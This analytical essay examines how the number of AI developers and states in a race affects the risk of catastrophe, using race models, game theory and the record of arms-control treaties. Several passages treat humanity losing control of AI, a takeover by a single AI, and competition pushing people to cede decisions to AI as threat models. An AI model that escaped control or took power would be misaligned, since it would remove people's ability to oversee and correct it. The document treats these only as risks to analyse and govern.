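Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes what could happen if neither sabotage nor deterrence stops the leader. The first project to build human-level AI has to decide whom that AI obeys. The most obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then also control the more advanced systems that the AI helps build. If an intelligence explosion followed, the board could soon have a decisive strategic advantage.

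Such a project might automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. It would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody meant to create one. It could still give power away, for example by publishing its models, but only if it chose to.

According to Forethought, the chance that one AI project ends up in charge depends on how fast AI progresses, how long the rapid progress lasts, and how much the project can do without outside help. It is less likely if takeoff is slow or if the project has to buy its chips from foreign companies. Among kinds of organization, a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government has soldiers and police, can monitor the company, and can take it over. If the government does take it over, we can infer little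 about who holds power afterwards from the number of companies that reached transformative AI.

A project run by one government has no such authority above it, but other countries could threaten war or withhold parts of the chip supply chain until it shared its models. A group of governments would be harder to resist, because it would have more military power and might control the whole supply chain. Forethought adds that countries left outside may steal models, cut corners on safety or launch attacks if they expect a world government. It therefore recommends giving them large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty.

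### One set of odds

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* uses two judgments to roughly estimate how the transition to superintelligence will end. It gives about a 17% chance of a unipolar outcome, 25% of a multipolar one, and 58% of an existential catastrophe, in which humanity is destroyed or loses power to AI.

| What the leading project attempts | Chance that it attempts this | Chance of avoiding catastrophe if it does | Result |
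|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unipolar outcome | 2/3 | 1/4 | 17% |
| Multipolar outcome | 1/3 | 3/4 | 25% |

The attempt at dominance has worse odds because a secret race leaves little time for safety work and could give control of the result to people who misuse it. In the estimate, a future without superintelligence is very unlikely, and there is about a 50% chance that the matter will be settled by the end of 2031.

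If the leading project is only as likely to seek dominance as to share power, the same survival odds give a 12.5% chance of a unipolar outcome, 37.5% of a multipolar one and 50% of catastrophe. The calculation also assumes that a project that avoids catastrophe gets the outcome it attempted. But in one of the accompanying stories, a state secretly seeks dominance, gets caught and has to join a multinational project, which counts as a multipolar outcome.

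The estimate's categories also differ from those used here in that a takeover by a single AI counts as a catastrophe, even though it leaves one actor in charge. So the chance that somebody or something ends up able to overrule everyone else could be much higher than 17%. The calculation doesn't include the number of actors, so the odds are the same for two competing states as for six.

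## How the number of actors changes the danger

Premise 3 concerns the dangers of a world with several powers, of which researchers have modelled the race to the bottom on safety most closely. More competitors usually make a race more dangerous, but they also make it harder for any one developer to dominate everyone else. Whether an extra actor makes the world safer depends on which of these effects is larger.

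### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of building a successful AI and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

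Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's victory. The cost is an extra chance *ε* of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which happens 1/*n* of the time. The gain and the cost are equal when

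*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, or *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If this is more than 1, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise, doubling the number of teams halves the level of safety. A team in a crowded race rarely wins, so it rarely suffers from its own safety cuts, but each cut still improves its chances of winning by the same amount.

The risk also depends on what the teams know about each other's capability. If each team knows only its own, the weaker teams take more risks. If every team knows everyone's, the strongest team wins, and it takes fewer precautions the closer the runner-up is in capability. The table applies the model's formulas with maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and *μ* = 2, so capability can add up to twice as much to a team's score as giving up all safety.

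| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually add danger, but they can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With *μ* = 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five. This happens because only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

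Hostility between teams can matter more than the number of teams. If no team knows its own or any other team's capability and *μ* is 2, three teams with an enmity of 1 have a 33% chance of disaster, while five teams with an enmity of 0.5 have a 20% chance. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust and sharing technology as well as merging teams.

### Gan's model of a race through takeoff

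The teams in this model choose their safety level once, and their choice does not affect how long development takes. Gan's model, which supplied the 18-month takeoff used earlier, represents development over time. Several labs go through the takeoff at the same time, each with its own chips. Every lab uses 5% of its compute for safety research and divides the rest between serving customers and research to make its models more capable.

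Slower development gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, and a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by 64%. But a powerful model is dangerous for every month it is in use, so a slower lab spends more months exposed. With Gan's inputs, the benefit of safety research outweighs the added exposure at the relevant speeds of development. If safety knowledge did not grow, slowing down would only add danger.

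A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. Otherwise, one lab wins a commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning it. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by *e^κ*, where *e* is now the usual mathematical constant and *κ* measures how much a head start matters. At the value Gan uses, 0.075, a lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, compared with one in three if all three were level.

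To find how fast the labs will go, add up the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole takeoff. This total is the cumulative hazard, and a total of *H* means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − *e*^(−*H*). Let *V* be the amount by which the total falls if every one of *N* labs finishes a month later. A lab that considers delaying alone by a month weighs three things:

- **Hazard.** It slows only one of the *N* labs, so the total falls by only *V*/*N*.
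- **Waiting.** It receives its payoff a month later, which costs it *r*, the monthly discount rate.
- **The prize.** It falls a month behind, which lowers its 1/*N* chance of winning by *κ*(1/*N*)(1 − 1/*N*). If *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs together stand to gain, the prize is worth *Nπ* times one lab's expected payoff. The loss is therefore *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* of that payoff.

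The lab accepts the delay if *V*/*N* is at least *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. A month of delay removes more hazard when labs are going fast than when they are going slowly, so they slow down until the two sides are equal. Multiplying both by *N* gives

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

If a common rule delays every lab by one month, the hazard falls by the full *V* and each lab's chance of winning the prize stays the same. The only downside is the wait, so labs acting together would slow down until *V* = *r*.

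If three labs are racing, the discount rate is 0.25% a month and the prize is worth half the total, the labs stop slowing down once another month of delay would cut the cumulative hazard by less than 0.083. Under a common rule, they would keep slowing down until another month would cut it by less than 0.0025, about a thirty-third as much. The threshold for racing labs is 0.050 with two labs and 0.106 with four.

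| Who sets the pace | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

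The third lab adds 22 percentage points of risk and the fourth adds 6. The fifth adds none, because by then the labs already spend everything except the fixed safety share on capability research and cannot race any harder.

Labs race because they want the prize and because they ignore the harm that their speed does to other labs, and each reason strengthens the other. When both apply, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. It would be 12% if the prize went to a random lab, and 33% if labs still competed for the prize but each took into account all the hazard from its own research.

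The second reason applies well beyond AI. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, notes that if an act's private gain and total harm are fixed, and each of *N* actors bears about 1/*N* of the harm, the temptation to act grows with *N*. An act that brings one actor a gain of 10 and does 60 in total harm leaves that actor worse off if there are three actors, because it bears 20 of the harm, but better off if there are ten, because it bears only 6.

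### Restraint by one lab, and shared findings

One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its compute, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% as large as the one that results when every lab follows the same limit.

If one lab slows down, its rivals might even speed up. In Gan's model of *N* labs, when one lab holds back slightly, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins. This multiple is 0 for two labs, 3 for three, 8 for four and 15 for five. A single rival therefore always slows down in response, but two or more rivals may speed up.

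Requiring labs to work on safety also has a limited effect. If every lab must use 25% of its compute for safety, the racing labs put the rest into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54%. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, will not slow the race.

If every lab published its capability research immediately, none could gain a head start, and there would be no race. More research by one lab would bring forward every lab's finish and raise every lab's hazard in the same proportion, so each lab would weigh an earlier finish against the greater hazard as a common rule would. In practice, labs publish after delays and keep some research secret, which restores part of the incentive to race. Publication also helps foreign competitors, an effect the model leaves out. Openness could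 therefore weaken the incentive to race among existing labs while bringing new actors into the race.

### How much depends on the inputs

The 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs all come from the AI Futures Project's illustrative example. Gan then chose *κ* so that three racing labs would use half their compute for capability research. The figures for three racing labs are therefore inputs, and the model calculates how much they change with two labs, four labs or a common rule.

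The gap between racing and a common rule is smaller when the technology is less dangerous. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The gap is also due less to the prize and more to the harm that labs ignore. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5% to 10%. When the probability at full speed is below about 12%, no value of *κ* makes the racing share equal to half of compute, because impatience and indifference to others' losses already push labs past half.

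Gan also considers a takeoff that lasts 36 months at full speed. If a month's head start counts for as much as before, three labs race less hard. They spend 33% of their compute on capability research and take 39 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 66%. If Gan instead raises *κ* until the labs again spend half their compute on research, the probability is 75%, and a common rule cuts it to 4% over 84 months. But both versions assume that full-speed development carries a 75% risk however long it takes, so they cannot be used to estimate how much safer a slow takeoff would be in itself.

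The assumption that matters most for the number of actors is how much danger each lab brings. In the main results, total hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs, so adding a fifth lab makes each of the other four less dangerous. Gan also tries a fixed hazard per lab. The racing threshold then becomes

*V* = 3*r* + 3*κ*(1 − 1/*N*)*π*,

which works out at 0.075 for two labs, 0.083 for three, 0.080 for four and 0.075 for five. Five labs would go no faster than two. They would still be more dangerous, because any of the five could cause the catastrophe. If two labs had a 50% chance of catastrophe between them, five labs at the same speed would have an 82% chance. In Gan's calculations, total risk rises with every added lab up to five.

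The labs in the model are companies in one country that compete for a commercial prize. States also compete for security, can attack one another, and have no government above them to enforce rules. The percentages illustrate how competition can raise risk but are not forecasts for the United States and China.

### Slower development and faster races

If extra competitors speed up a race, causation runs both ways. Slower development lets in more actors, and more actors make development faster.

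Suppose that two labs start level and a third is 20 months behind. Two racing labs take 27.7 months in Gan's main results, so the third has time to catch up if the leaders don't expect a new competitor. But if they do expect one, they race as three labs would and take 18 months, which is too fast for the third to catch up. In practice, the effect would be weaker, because a lab that is 20 months behind is less of a threat than the equally advanced rivals in the model.

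This feedback probably cannot cancel a large technical slowdown. When the full-speed takeoff doubles from 18 to 36 months, a takeoff with three labs takes 39 months. If new competitors push every lab to spend 95% of its compute on capability research, Gan's formula gives a takeoff of 31 months. Racing removes 8 of the 21 extra months, but followers still have far more time than they had at first.

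Voluntary restraint is more fragile. Two labs take almost ten months longer than three to reach transformative AI only because they choose to spend less on capability research. A new competitor gives them a reason to spend more, which could eliminate the delay that allowed it to enter. However, if each lab carries a fixed hazard, the incentive to speed up stops growing after the third lab.

### When rivals hold each other back

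In Gan's model, each new firm brings its own compute. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among more firms, and still finds that adding firms increases both speed and danger. Each firm splits its resources between speed and safety, and gives a larger share to speed when there are more firms. Together, the two models suggest that adding firms increases danger whether or not they bring new compute.

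When the number of firms passes a certain threshold, they race even though reaching human-level AI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose the winner gains 100 unless there is a catastrophe, which has a probability of 40% and costs every firm 200. Building the AI is then worth 60 − 80 = −20 to a firm that is certain to win, so it would prefer that nobody built it. But if four others are racing anyway, a firm that stays out expects to lose 80. Joining gives it a one-in-five chance of winning and reduces its expected loss to 68, so it joins as long as its own entry adds little to the risk.

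The same threshold determines whether extra resources improve safety. More resources per firm always bring the AI sooner, but when there are few firms they can also make it safer, because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the economists work, this favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The danger also depends on the kind of actor, since adding a government project that puts safety first could reduce it, partly by making private firms more cautious.

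The economists are also more hopeful than Gan about restraint by one firm. They find that when one firm credibly commits to caution, its competitors slow down, which can leave everyone better off. Gan's condition for slight restraint suggests that this may depend on the number of rivals and the value of the prize.

Fear of catastrophe can stop a race even without a rule. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose how fast to develop, up to a speed of 1, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*. Both risk disaster whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold. Profits grow at rate *α* with a firm's own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. If the risk above the threshold is a constant *λ*, there are three cases:

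- When *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is stable and lasting restraint is not.
- When *λ* is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, both are stable.
- When *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, restraint is stable and unconditional racing is not.

With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a risk of 0.9, two firms will each do what they expect the other to do, whether that is holding back or racing.

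*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that players race however large the catastrophe is. It assumes that the winner gains a sizeable advantage, so a player that waits risks coming second. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that holds back loses some profit but can respond to its rival and resume at any time. The two models therefore disagree partly about whether a short lead in AI would be decisive.

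Being able to respond to rivals also changes the value of information about them. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing about rivals usually adds danger, but their teams choose only once, so a team that learns of a close rival can only cut its precautions. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder. For example, if firms reveal their models six months after building them, and the safety threshold rises at half of top speed, a firm that cheats gains three months' worth of full-speed progress before its rival notices.

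A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), analyses firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when another stops, they all stop by a definite point, and this part of the argument extends to any number of firms. If firms learn that another has stopped only after a long enough delay, racing until disaster can become self-enforcing. It is the only outcome if each firm doubts too strongly that its rival would ever stop.

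Their results on trust cover two firms, but trust is probably harder to maintain in a larger group. If each rival independently has a 95% chance of being willing to stop, the chance that all of a firm's rivals are willing falls from 95% with one rival to about 77% with five.

### What more actors protect against

A single developer has nobody to race against, so Gan's condition becomes *V* = *r*, which gives the same pace as a common rule. But there is also nobody to stop that developer from abusing its power. Rendall and colleagues accept that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and they warn that an American monopoly could defeat dictators abroad but could also empower them inside the United States.

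A monopoly also imposes one developer's values and mistakes on everyone. Suppose a government with unchecked power has a 20% chance of permanently imposing a terrible ideology. If three governments hold equal power and the ideology lasts only if all three adopt it, the chance falls to 0.8%, assuming they choose independently. The chance would be much higher if the three copied one another or trained their AI on the same flawed principles.

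Other mistakes become more likely as the number of actors grows, because any one actor can make them for everyone. One example is releasing a superintelligence that its developers wrongly believe is safe. If each developer has an independent 10% chance of making this error, the chance that at least one makes it is 10% with one developer, 19% with two and 41% with five. Rendall and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome. Having more actors therefore protects against errors that others can resist or reverse, but adds danger when one actor alone can make an irreversible error.

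Gan's figures allow a rough comparison between a monopoly and a race. Suppose that permanent tyranny is as bad as a catastrophe and that only a monopoly can lead to it. One careful developer has about a 94% chance of avoiding catastrophe, while three racing labs have a 25% chance. The race is better only if the monopoly has more than a 73% chance of becoming a tyranny. If full-speed development carries only a 25% risk of catastrophe, the chances of avoiding it are 96% and 75%, and the race is better once the chance of tyranny exceeds 22%. So people who agree about the risk of tyranny can still disagree about whether one developer is better than three, because they disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

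This comparison makes the race look too safe, because a race can also end with one actor in charge. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that this may happen even if several transformative AI systems appear at once. They also expect people to do badly if several AI systems stay in balance for a long time. Companies that rely on slow human decisions would lose to companies that let AI decide, so competition would push people to give up control. On this view, many actors protect people from concentrated power only while people still direct the AI.

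### The three risks of a race between the United States and China

Rendall and colleagues describe three risks that states face in racing to superintelligence: a rival may overtake them, the competition may start a war, and humanity may lose control of AI. A country that speeds up to avoid the first risk tends to increase the other two.

**A rival may overtake the United States.** A race makes it more likely that some country will soon gain a decisive advantage, but at most one can come first, and it may not be the United States. With more contenders, each has a smaller chance of winning, so more states have reason to prefer that nobody wins.

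**The competition may start a war.** Military AI could leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power might automate its launch decisions. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Rivals would also struggle to judge their relative strength, since AI is harder to count than missiles and a secret cyberattack might already have disabled a country's defences. Both sides could therefore enter a war expecting to win.

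A state might also attack to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt this, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and nuclear powers would be reluctant to bomb each other's data centres. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for a crisis to start.

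A slow takeoff adds to this risk by leaving more time for a crisis to occur and increasing the number of states that might be involved. Six powers form 15 pairs of possible enemies, compared with one pair for two powers. But a slow takeoff also makes it less likely that a rival will become unbeatable within weeks, and that prospect is the strongest motive for a preventive attack.

**Humanity may lose control of AI.** Racing leaves less time and money for alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend. It also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on safety research. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working toward human-level AI, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects are far from the frontier, but a slow takeoff or a late arrival would give some of them time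 to get closer.

Loss of control, unlike the other two risks, can occur with only one developer. A monopoly removes the pressure to hurry but does not solve the alignment problem. Loss of control harms the winner along with everyone else, so a state that understood the risk would have less reason to race. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that officials might nevertheless accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

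A state can build advanced AI without racing to do so. *Against racing to AGI* defines a state as racing if the main aim of its AI policy is to reach human-level AI before others. Such a state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China meets this definition. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they trace much of the talk of a race to the American technology industry. The United States has not consistently fit this definition either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China.

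A state could still start racing because it believes another state already is. A Chinese government that had no plan to race might feel forced to if it concluded that the United States was racing. This could happen with only two states, and even six might not race at all if each believed the others were holding back.

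## Whether agreement becomes easier or harder when development is slower

If states race mainly because each expects the others to race, an agreement could reassure all of them at once. Slower development makes an agreement harder to reach because more actors have to consent, but easier because they have longer to negotiate.

### What extra actors do to the negotiations

A rule that binds every actor needs every actor's consent. If each actor independently has an 80% chance of accepting a given text, two actors will both accept it 64% of the time, four will all accept it 41% of the time, and six 26%. The real decline is probably smaller, because the same evidence tends to persuade or put off everyone. But a holdout in a larger group can also do more damage by refusing, so the last actor to sign can ask for more in return.

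Latecomers are likely to hold out against a freeze because it locks in their disadvantage. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks with the United States on the grounds that its arsenal is far smaller, as Renshaw and Hunnicutt report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). An AI company nine months behind the leader would object to a freeze today for the same reason. It would prefer a limit somewhat above the leader's present level, so that it could catch up while the leader waited. The leader would then lose its lead. The further apart the actors are in capability, the harder it is to find a limit that suits them all.

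Each actor also knows its own capability better than its rivals do, so each has to judge how capable the others are. Two actors have to make two such judgments, while four have to make twelve, because each must judge three rivals. Any of them may have reasons to mislead the rest. A developer close to automating its research might hide this to avoid limits, while a weaker one might exaggerate its progress to win concessions.

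Cheating is a problem in groups of any size. In Gan's model of racing labs, a voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. A lab that finishes a month early while the others keep their word raises its expected payoff by about 2.4% if there are two labs, 2.7% if there are three and 2.6% if there are four. Each lab's gain from cheating therefore hardly depends on the number of labs, but a larger group has more labs that might cheat. If each member has a 5% chance of breaking the rule in any year, and one breach ends the agreement, it lasts about ten years on average with two members and a little over five with four.

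### What the extra time can do

Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that in a slow takeoff, concern about AI would spread much more widely. People would see the danger as imminent, and work on it might get at least as much support as work on climate change. They guessed that this could produce hundreds of times as much safety work as had been done before. Researchers would also know what kind of AI they were dealing with, so their work could be several times more valuable.

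Their essay is about safety research, but the argument extends to treaties. Governments find it easier to negotiate over a danger that voters have heard of, and easier to write rules for systems that exist. But in the case of climate change, wide concern got nearly every state to sign an agreement without getting them to accept limits strict enough to reverse the rise in emissions. Governments signed a climate convention in 1992 and stronger agreements in 1997 and 2015, and the world still emits more carbon dioxide than it did in 1992.

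Commercial stakes grow over the same period. If a safety rule cost an AI company a tenth of its revenue, a company earning $10 billion a year would lose $1 billion, and might accept that if its founders were worried enough. Once it earns $500 billion a year, the same rule would cost it $50 billion, and shareholders, employees and a finance minister who depends on the taxes would all have reasons to oppose it. Armed forces that have come to rely on the company's systems may object too.

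Slower development could make agreement easier, because a long takeoff leaves more time for small and medium-sized accidents, which frighten customers and regulators while there is still time to respond. A company worth a trillion dollars also has more to lose from a disaster than a start-up does. Nobody has measured whether concern grows faster than the stakes, and the answer may depend on whether the accidents come early.

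The Cuban missile crisis shows that a scare can speed up agreement. American, British and Soviet diplomats had been discussing a ban on nuclear tests since 1958 without reaching an agreement. By June 1963, eight months after the crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to set up a hotline, and in August the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The last round of talks took less than two weeks. They were quick because four years of argument had already shown that the disagreement was over inspections for underground tests, and the negotiators left those tests out.

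This suggests that time helps most when diplomats use it before the shock arrives. Years of waiting for transformative AI could be as useful for this as a long takeoff, and Forethought lists more time to build resources and strategic understanding as an advantage of a later date. But early work can become outdated. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* points out that if AI changes the world a great deal before it becomes superhuman, work on policy and institutions might be irrelevant by the time it matters. For example, if algorithms become three times as efficient every year, then after three years a treaty that caps the computing used in a training run would permit models that once needed 27 times the cap. A standing body that can revise the cap would stay useful longer than a fixed cap.

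Repeated contact also does not guarantee that two governments understand each other. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, both sides announced a relationship of "strategic stability". *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two official accounts and finds that the governments meant different things by the phrase. Washington presented a set of deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine. Such ambiguity can be useful at a summit, but in a treaty on training runs it would leave each side free to think the other was cheating.

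### When an agreement is worth more

As before, the value of seeking an agreement is the risk it would remove multiplied by the chance of success. The risks in the table are Gan's results for racing labs and for a common rule, and the chances of success are invented.

| | Two actors | Four actors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Risk without an agreement | 53% | 81% |
| Risk with an agreement | 6% | 6% |
| Risk removed | 47 points | 75 points |
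| Chance of success | 40% | 10% |
| Value of seeking an agreement | 18.8 points | 7.5 points |

A greater need for governance does not by itself make governance more worth pursuing. With four actors, the need for an agreement is 60% greater, but seeking one is worth less than half as much. It would be worth more only if the chance of success with four actors exceeded 25%.

If two actors have a 40% chance of agreeing and decide independently, each has a 63% chance of accepting. Four such actors would all accept 16% of the time, which is below the 25% needed. If the extra time made each of them 71% likely to accept, the chance for four would reach 25%. Five actors, who run the same 81% risk in Gan's model, would each have to be about 76% likely to accept. These are fairly modest improvements, so a slow takeoff that added two or three actors could still raise the value of seeking an agreement,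 provided that the extra time made governments more willing.

The value of another year of diplomacy depends on how much it would raise the chance of success. Each extra percentage point removes 0.47 points of risk with two actors and 0.75 with four. If a year of work raised the chance by five points with two actors but only two points with four, it would remove about 2.4 points of risk in the first case and 1.5 in the second. If it raised both chances by the same amount, it would remove more risk with four actors, even if their chance of success were only 10%.

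A less ambitious agreement may reduce expected risk more than a strict one if it is more likely to be accepted. With three racing labs, Gan's common rule cuts the risk from 75% to 6% if there is no limit on delay, but only to 47% if the rule may add at most 12 months. If the milder rule has a 40% chance of acceptance, it reduces expected risk by 11.2 percentage points. The strict rule would then reduce expected risk more only if its chance of acceptance were above 16%.

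Gan's model covers only companies in one country and assumes that they comply with the common rule. A treaty that one side kept and the other secretly broke could leave the honest side worse off than no treaty. The calculation also omits the harm that a failed attempt at agreement can do, such as when negotiations collapse and each side becomes convinced that the other intends to race.

### How many actors have to sign

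The analysis so far has assumed that each actor has a veto. In practice, the number of actors that must sign an agreement can be very different from the number that exist.

Suppose the four actors are two American companies and two Chinese ones. All four companies race, which gives a risk of 81%, but each government can bind its own companies by law, so a treaty needs only two signatures. If the two governments have a 40% chance of agreeing, seeking the treaty is worth 30 points. That is more than in either case in the table, because four actors create the risk but only two have to agree. Premise 1 and the conclusion of the original argument fit together best in a case like this.

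A government can get its companies to agree quickly when it asks little of them. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, which, as Gan notes, sets no penalties. A binding limit on the speed of AI development would probably need legislation, which each government would have to pass despite opposition from the companies it would restrain.

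Governments could use chip sales to extend a small agreement to actors that never signed it. By Epoch AI's count, about 82% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and China. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. If a few governments refused to sell large quantities of chips to anyone who rejected the limit, and could verify where the chips went, a developer elsewhere would find it hard to exceed the limit.

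This leverage may not last through a long slowdown. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip China can buy under licence, as they try to build their own, and that they are probably many years behind. According to Asia Times (2026), the consensus in China is that more controls will only push Chinese companies further toward self-sufficiency. A handful of governments may control the chip supply throughout a two-year takeoff, but if transformative AI is fifteen years away, several countries may have independent supply chains by then, and an agreement would need all of them to sign. People who expect frontier AI to spread widely by 2035, as just over half of the experts in the Council on Foreign Relations survey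 did, should therefore also expect an agreement to need more signatories.

Chip controls do not stop people from using models that anyone can already download, because running a model takes far less computing than training it. A two-party deal also depends on both parties wanting one, but the states that control the chips also have the best chance of winning a race.

### The record of arms control

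Arms control offers some evidence on whether fewer parties reach agreement faster or make agreements that last longer. The table lists ten well-known treaties and the time each took from the first formal talks or draft to signature.

| Treaty | States that negotiated it | Time to negotiate | In force |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 5 | 3 months | 1923–1936 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 3 | almost 5 years | since 1963 |
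| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 17 | almost 3 years | since 1970 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 2 | 2.5 years | 1972–2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | about 25 | almost 3 years | since 1975 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 2 | 6 years | 1988–2019 |
| START I | 2 | 9 years | 1994–2009 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | about 40 | 12 years | since 1997 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 38 to 61 | almost 3 years | never |
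| New START | 2 | 1 year | 2011–2026 |

The four two-party treaties took a median of a little over four years, while the other six took just under three. All four have ended, after 15 to 31 years, but four of the other six are still in force. A treaty between two states ends when either one leaves, as happened when the United States left the missile treaties of 1972 and 1987. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has many more parties, remained in force after North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

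The number of parties may still matter. The list includes only treaties that governments signed, so it leaves out large negotiations that failed. The treaties with many members also required most of them to give up weapons they did not have and often did not want, which would not be true of several countries close to transformative AI. A treaty can also stay in force while a member violates it. The Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections.

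The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the clearest case of vetoes blocking an agreement. In 1996, its drafters required 44 named states to ratify it before it could take effect. More than 180 countries have signed, but nine of the 44, including the United States, China and India, have not ratified it or, in Russia's case, have withdrawn ratification. Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force. If it could have taken effect with fewer members, it would have been weaker but in force.

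Other negotiators avoided this problem by settling the main points in a small group. In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the rest of the committee worked from those. The treaty now has about 190 members. Three governments wrote the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and more than 120 have joined it. But two newcomers to nuclear weapons, France and China, refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Their tests were a nuisance, but an AI agreement might fail in its purpose if two countries outside it had uncontrolled superhuman AI.

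If diplomats had started from nothing when takeoff began, two of the ten treaties could have been negotiated within an 18-month takeoff, and six within a three-year one. The two fastest had advantages that an AI treaty would currently lack. The Washington treaty limited battleships, which naval attachés could easily count, and the negotiators of New START could borrow definitions and inspection rules from START I. Ratification also takes time. START I came into force more than three years after it was signed, and the Chemical Weapons Convention more than four.

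Adding one power to an established pair has proved hard. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The United States has wanted China in any successor, and China has declined. On November 19, 2026, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen, promising a dialogue on nuclear risks but giving no date for it. Renshaw and Hunnicutt report that the three leaders announced no arms-control commitments. A day earlier, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) had said that clear instructions to start such dialogues would count as a significant outcome.

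### Official talks as of December 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first governmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Chinese government, the two sides discussed AI's risks and how to govern them, and China argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for global rules. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue then stalled.

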